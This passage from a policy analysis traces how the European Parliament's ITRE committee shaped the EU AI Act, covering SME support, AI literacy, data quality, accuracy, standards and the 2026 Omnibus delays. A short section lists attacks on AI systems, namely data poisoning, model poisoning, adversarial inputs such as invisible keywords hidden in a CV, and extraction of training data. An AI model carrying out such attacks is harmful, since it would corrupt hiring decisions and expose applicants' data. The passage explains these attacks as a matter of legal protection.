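- lower fees for conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), depending on a company's size, its stage of development and demand in its market;
- regular reviews by the Commission of what compliance costs SMEs, and work with member states to reduce it.

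The committee dropped the draft's grace period on fines and its proposal to use existing public funds to help with compliance costs. The remaining support was mostly advice and priority treatment, with very little money.

Parliament's mandate kept ITRE's version of Article 55 almost unchanged. The lead committees had to accept ITRE's amendments to that article, so Parliament's position on it can fairly be attributed to the opinion.

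Article 62 of the Act keeps most of the list. It gives priority to SMEs with a registered office or a branch in the Union, so an American start-up with a branch in Dublin qualifies. Other SMEs can still apply. The duty to review compliance costs moved to a recital, so it is no longer binding. The same recital includes another ITRE idea, from amendment 15, that companies that have only just outgrown the "small" category should keep their access to support because they may still lack lawyers and training.

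#### What compliance costs

Maydell justified the cost reviews with figures from the Commission's impact assessment, but the draft misprints them, with sums such as "7 0000" and "3 5000" euros. The Commission had estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that makes €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. (The draft's lower total, €9,500, implies that Maydell used €3,500 as the minimum for verification.)

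These figures are too low for many companies. Maydell noted that consultants, auditors and staff time could add to them. They also do not appear to include the cost of a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that Article 17 requires of every provider of a high-risk system. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the research institute CEPS, estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. A company that already makes medical devices or machinery probably has most of the procedures. The essay company would have none, and creating them could cost more than its product is worth.

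The Act let microenterprises (fewer than ten staff) meet some of the Article 17 requirements in a simplified way. The Omnibus extends this to all SMEs that have no partner or linked companies. This could save the most of any 2026 change for small firms, but the amount depends on guidelines the Commission has to write.

#### Larger companies

The Omnibus also extends some of the relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 staff and stay within a financial limit. They can now use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the law expressly requires their quality management to be proportionate to their size. The European Parliament noted in its March 2026 amendments that SMEs make up 99.8% of EU companies, so the extension adds few companies.

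Lower maximum fines may be the change that matters most to small mid-caps. If a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million broke the rules for high-risk systems, the maximum fine used to be €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever was higher. Now the lower figure applies, which for this company is €3 million. It could still be fined up to €35 million for a banned practice, as before. For SMEs, the lower figure applies in both cases.

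The Omnibus gives small mid-caps priority in the AI Office's sandbox but does not change Article 62, so only SMEs have priority in national sandboxes. Reduced fees for conformity assessment also remain limited to SMEs.

### AI literacy

Amendment 28 defined AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed "for compliance with and enforcement of" the Act. The definition had no practical effect, because the adopted opinion uses the term only once more, in a recital on help for small companies. It was also narrow, because a teacher who knew every legal duty attached to essay-marking software, but not that the software marked some children unfairly, might have counted as literate.

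Parliament's mandate required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Article 4 of the Act kept this duty but softened it with the words "to their best extent", and it has applied since February 2025. The Act's definition of AI literacy starts with the same "skills, knowledge and understanding" as ITRE's, but it also covers awareness of what AI can do well and what harm it can cause, and it includes the people a system affects.

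In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove companies' duty to support AI literacy and instead have the Commission and member states encourage training. It argued that the duty was ineffective and a burden on smaller firms. The Council also wanted a voluntary approach, while Parliament wanted to keep an obligation. The result is what A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls a binding "obligation of means". Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

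The change is smaller than it sounds, since "to their best extent" was never a guarantee. A school that uses the essay software must still train its teachers, and a regulator could still object if it did nothing, but it will be harder to prove that a short online course was inadequate. The Act's list of fines for companies leaves out Article 4, so penalties depend on national law in most cases. For providers supervised by the AI Office, the Omnibus appears to allow fines for breaking any provision that applies to them, including Article 4.

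### The Advisory Council

Maydell's draft would have let the planned European AI Board, made up of national authorities, invite developers, data scientists and small companies to its meetings. The adopted opinion went further in amendments 16 and 81, which created an Advisory Council with members from industry, research, civil society and standards organisations, drawn from all member states. The Board would appoint the members and publish their names and recommendations. The Council could choose a representative to attend the Board's meetings and take part in its work.

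Parliament's mandate had an advisory forum with a similar purpose, attached to a new AI Office that would have replaced the Board. Article 67 of the Act also sets up a forum, to advise the Board and the Commission. The Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the three European standards organisations. The forum must publish a yearly report on its work. ITRE had wanted the forum's representatives to attend the Board's meetings. The Act gives them no right to do so, but the Board may invite them to its sub-groups as observers.

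## Data quality, accuracy, security and standards

Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider has to show that the system's data, accuracy and security are good enough. ITRE amended the rules on all three in Articles 10 and 15, as well as Articles 40 and 41, which cover the technical standards that most companies will use to prove compliance. Of these four articles, ITRE had exclusive competence only over Article 15, and the committee's wording is easiest to trace there.

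### How good the data must be

A developer uses training data to build a model, validation data to tune it and testing data to measure the result. The Commission's 2021 text required all three to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". In her notes to the draft opinion, Maydell wrote that a data set with no errors "is not feasible". She added that promising error-free data would give users a false sense of reliability, and that data with gaps can still be valuable.

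Maydell was right about errors, since any large collection of records contains some. But her amendment would also have softened the requirements for relevance and representativeness to best efforts, which her argument did not cover.

| Text | Relevant and representative | Free of errors | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Required | Required | Required |
| Maydell's draft, March 2022 | Best efforts | Best efforts to vet, by industry standards | Best efforts to vet, by industry standards |
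| Adopted opinion, June 2022 | Best possible efforts | Best possible efforts to vet | Not mentioned |
| Mandate, June 2023 | Required, but only "sufficiently" representative | Appropriate vetting | As complete as possible |
| The Act, 2024 | Required, but only "sufficiently" representative | To the best extent possible | To the best extent possible |

Amendment 35 would have given providers a second defence by applying all the quality criteria in Article 10 only as far as was technically feasible, taking into account the state of the art and the "specific market segment". The draft included the feasibility limit but did not mention market segments. The adopted opinion is also inconsistent, because amendment 44 removes "free of errors" from the article but amendment 6 keeps the phrase in the matching recital.

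#### A recruitment data set

Suppose a company builds software to screen applicants for engineering jobs. It trains the model on 10,000 old applications, each labeled by whether the applicant got an interview. The degree is wrong in 300 applications, and another 1,000 lack employment dates. Only 500 of the 10,000 came from women, who now make up a quarter of applicants.

Under the Commission's text, the 300 wrong degrees would have been a breach even if correcting them changed nobody's ranking. Under ITRE's text, the company would have had to check for errors and try to find more applications from women. If it tried hard and failed, it could still have sold software that judged women less reliably.

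Article 10(3) of the Act, reproduced in *Article 10*, requires the company to correct errors and fill gaps only as far as possible, but its data must be "sufficiently representative". If 500 applications are too few, the company fails this requirement whatever its intentions. The Act does not say how many would be enough.

The objection to ITRE's version is that it weakens protection against discrimination. If hiring software wrongly rejects a woman, she loses the job whether or not the company did its best, and she cannot check its efforts. She could still rely on equality law, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong. The objection is strong for representativeness and much weaker for stray errors, so the Act draws the line in a better place than the opinion did.

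#### Accurate records of unfair decisions

The labels could be a bigger problem than the errors. If managers used to interview fewer women than equally qualified men, the labels would accurately record unfair decisions, and a model trained on them could learn to prefer men even if the data contained no errors.

The duty to examine data for bias is therefore more useful here than a ban on errors. Maydell's draft limited that duty to biases likely to affect health and safety or to cause illegal discrimination. The committee extended it to biases likely to harm fundamental rights and to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs. The recruitment software would create such a loop if the company retrained it on applicants the software had already filtered.

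The Act's *Article 10 Data and data governance* covers the same harms and also mentions feedback loops. It goes further than ITRE's article by requiring measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases that a provider finds. ITRE's version of Article 15 required mitigation only for feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they are on sale.

Looking for bias sometimes requires sensitive information, such as job applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose. The Digital Omnibus on AI moves that permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. An employer could now use such data to test its recruitment software for bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not pass the data on, and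 it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Some of ITRE's smaller changes have counterparts in the Act. Providers must document how they collected their data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it. They must also consider the "contextual" setting in which people will use the system. The Act has no counterpart to amendment 37, which would have let providers rely on a data supplier's assurances about how it had collected and prepared the data. Under that amendment, the recruitment company could have bought its applications from a broker and relied on the broker's assurances about much of their quality.

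#### Whose wording was it?

ITRE's phrase "appropriately vetted for errors" reached Parliament's mandate, but negotiators did not keep it. The Act's phrase, "to the best extent possible", was in the Council's position, which member states adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union (2023). Maydell got a more realistic rule on errors, but it uses the Council's wording rather than ITRE's.

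The lead committees' compromise texts can help with such questions because they list the amendments that each text covers. A batch of draft compromises from October 2022 shows how misleading a resemblance can be. It proposed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaking the data rules, exactly the figures in Maydell's March draft. But it credits them to amendment 2845, from the Renew group, and ITRE had dropped the idea by then. The batch covers only the bill's final titles, which ITRE did not amend, so it cannot settle who wrote the data rules. (The Act has no separate fine for bad data, so the usual maximum for high-risk systems applies.)

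### Measuring accuracy

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A single accuracy figure can be nearly meaningless. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, software that rejects everyone is 95% accurate but finds no suitable applicants. A more useful report would give, separately for men and women, the share of suitable applicants that the software finds and the share of its recommended applicants who are suitable.

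Maydell thought Europe lacked common measures of this kind. She argued that standards bodies decide what a system should achieve, but somebody else has to work out how to measure it. Under her draft, the planned AI Board would work towards a European benchmarking authority that would bring together national benchmarking and metrology (measurement science) institutes. The authority could have been a new institute or a subgroup of the Board. Her models for it were France's national testing laboratory, the LNE, and a software measurement group at NIST, the American standards institute.

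The committee dropped the authority but kept the meetings of national institutes. Under amendment 47, the Board would convene them and issue non-binding guidance on measuring accuracy and robustness, meaning how well a system copes with errors and unexpected conditions. The draft had also included cybersecurity. In its mandate, Parliament kept the paragraph almost word for word but gave the job to its proposed AI Office.

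Article 15(2) of the Act is weaker still. It requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities, among others. It does not require the Commission to issue guidance and sets no deadline.

Even so, the paragraph opens with nearly the same words as amendment 47, about addressing "the technical aspects of how to measure the appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness". This is firmer evidence of ITRE's influence than the similar wording on sandboxes. Since ITRE alone was responsible for Article 15, Parliament's version very probably came from the opinion, and the Act keeps the opening words of that version, though less of the idea behind them.

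ITRE's other changes on accuracy had mixed results:

- Amendment 49 required accuracy statements to be clear and free of misleading claims. In the Act this became a recital that merely urges providers to communicate clearly.
- Amendment 8 warned that a declared level of accuracy is no proof of future performance. The recruitment software might get worse as job titles and qualifications change, for instance. The Act does not repeat the warning, though it requires consistent performance throughout a system's life.
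- Amendment 50 changed "resilient" to "as resilient as possible" for errors and faults. Article 15(4) uses the same phrase.
- Amendment 9 asked users to make sure that trade-offs between robustness and accuracy did not harm minorities. The Act omits this, which is probably for the best, because an employer that buys finished software can rarely change that trade-off.

The committee dropped the draft's proposal to require only a "reasonably expected" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Maydell had argued that the proposal would match product safety law, since buyers expect different things from software and hardware.

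### Attacks on AI systems

Ordinary cybersecurity protects computers and networks, but AI systems have further weaknesses. Amendment 54 named four kinds of attack:

- Data poisoning: an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, such as fake applications that teach the recruitment software to favour one college.
- Model poisoning: an attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a language model that the company downloads and builds on.
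- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: an attacker designs an input to make a finished model fail, perhaps by hiding invisible keywords in a CV.
- Confidentiality attacks: an attacker questions or probes a model to extract private training data or copy the model itself.

The Commission's text required measures, where appropriate, to prevent and control data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws". Maydell's draft would have made these measures optional by changing "shall include" to "may include". The committee restored "shall" in June. It also added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the list, and asked providers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them.

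Article 15(5) of the Act contains all of these additions in almost the same words, so ITRE is probably the source of the wording, as with benchmarking. The Act omits only the end of ITRE's sentence, about flaws "which could lead to harmful decision-making". The omission is an improvement because readers could have applied that condition to the whole list. Stealing applicants' records from a model harms the applicants even if the model's decisions stay the same.

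#### Security by design and by default

Amendment 46 required high-risk systems to follow "the principle of security by design and by default". Security by design means planning for attacks from the start of development. Security by default means that a product is safe with its original settings. The recruitment software, for example, would not arrive with applicants' files open to every employee. The mandate included the phrase, but Article 15(1) of the Act does not.

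The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with software or a network connection, fills much of the gap. It requires a secure default configuration and obliges manufacturers to provide security updates for a support period, usually of at least five years. ITRE had called for updates throughout a product's lifetime, but only in a recital.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, high-risk AI systems that meet that Act's essential requirements also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus repeats this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment software. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover every online service, so some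 AI systems will have to meet Article 15 without relying on this rule.

### How standards prove compliance

Requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data are too vague for an engineer to test. Harmonised standards are meant to turn them into procedures. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

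A regulator can still rebut the presumption by showing that a system breaks the law. Companies may also prove compliance without following the standard, but that usually takes more work and carries more risk. For some biometric systems, providers can do their own assessment only if they fully apply the standards. Otherwise, they must use an outside body.

As drafted, Maydell's amendment to Article 40 would have abolished the presumption of conformity by replacing the Commission's only paragraph with a sentence about helping SMEs take part in writing standards. This was surely a mistake, since she calls the sentence a "further supporting measure" in her note and does not mention removing anything. The committee kept the Commission's paragraph and added four new ones.

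| Amendment | ITRE's proposal | Article 40 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | The Commission ensures that standards development considers risks to fundamental rights, the environment and society | No general duty; some references to fundamental rights and energy use |
| 56 | The process is open to stakeholders, including SMEs | Participants must seek balanced representation and effective participation |
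| 57 | The Commission directs funds to help them take part | Nothing |
| 58 | The Commission reviews standards before publication and reports on whether they satisfy 55 and 56 | No special report |

These proposals addressed a weakness in how standards are set. A standard on bias might have to define how large a difference between men and women is acceptable, which is partly a political question. The people who answer it are mostly experts whose employers can afford to send them to years of meetings. Maydell noted that SMEs are underrepresented in standards bodies, which makes the standards more likely to be unworkable for small firms. Charities and trade unions, whose members may have to live with the standards, are also underrepresented.

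Amendments 57 and 58 would have changed less than they appear to, because the EU's general law on standards already allows grants for organisations that represent SMEs, consumers and workers, and requires the Commission to check a standard against its original request. ITRE would have added a duty to provide such funding and a report that outsiders could criticise, but the Act includes neither.

The Council also influenced the Act's version of Article 40. Agence Europe reported that member states discussed a French compromise on the article on 22 February 2022, nine days before the date of Maydell's draft, and that the compromise already set objectives for the standards. The Act's duty to promote balanced participation resembles amendment 56, but it refers to rules that apply to all European standards, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the duty came from the amendment.

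#### Common specifications

The Commission's 2021 proposal allowed it to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, when there were no standards, when it considered them insufficient, or when a particular safety or fundamental rights concern needed attention. Like standards, these specifications create a presumption of conformity.

Amendment 59 narrowed only the last of these grounds. It would have required the concern to be "specific and pressing" and one that new standards could not settle. This limit was weak because the Commission could still have acted by declaring the existing standards insufficient.

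Article 41 of the Act is much stricter. The Commission must first request a standard. It can adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that does not comply with the request or adequately address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable time. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation has nearly the same conditions, so the Act probably follows a general model for product laws. ITRE also wanted tighter conditions, but Article 41 was not based on its amendment.

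The opinion also called on the Commission to adopt common specifications on how risk management should consider children (Amendment 11). The Act directly requires providers to consider whether their system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

### Late standards and the new dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures aimed at making the main standards available in the last quarter of 2026. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the usual final vote. The measures saved time but were hard to reconcile with the wide participation that ITRE had wanted, although the public enquiry remained open to comments.

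A finished standard does not immediately create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still has to assess it and publish a reference to it. In July 2026 the Omnibus cited continuing delays to standards and common specifications, along with the slow appointment of national authorities, as reasons to postpone the high-risk rules.

The final law came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It keeps the start dates that negotiators agreed in May: December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were available, with those dates as the latest possible. Under the final text, the rules start on those dates even if the standards are still missing. Companies can therefore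 plan with more certainty, but they may have to comply without the tools whose absence led to the delay.

The Omnibus takes machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own. For products that remain under both the AI Act and another product law, the Commission must request standards that help companies comply with both.

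The delay could last much longer for systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of its recruitment software before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private employer could go on using software trained on the 10,000 old applications for years, and Article 10 would not require anyone to fix the data.
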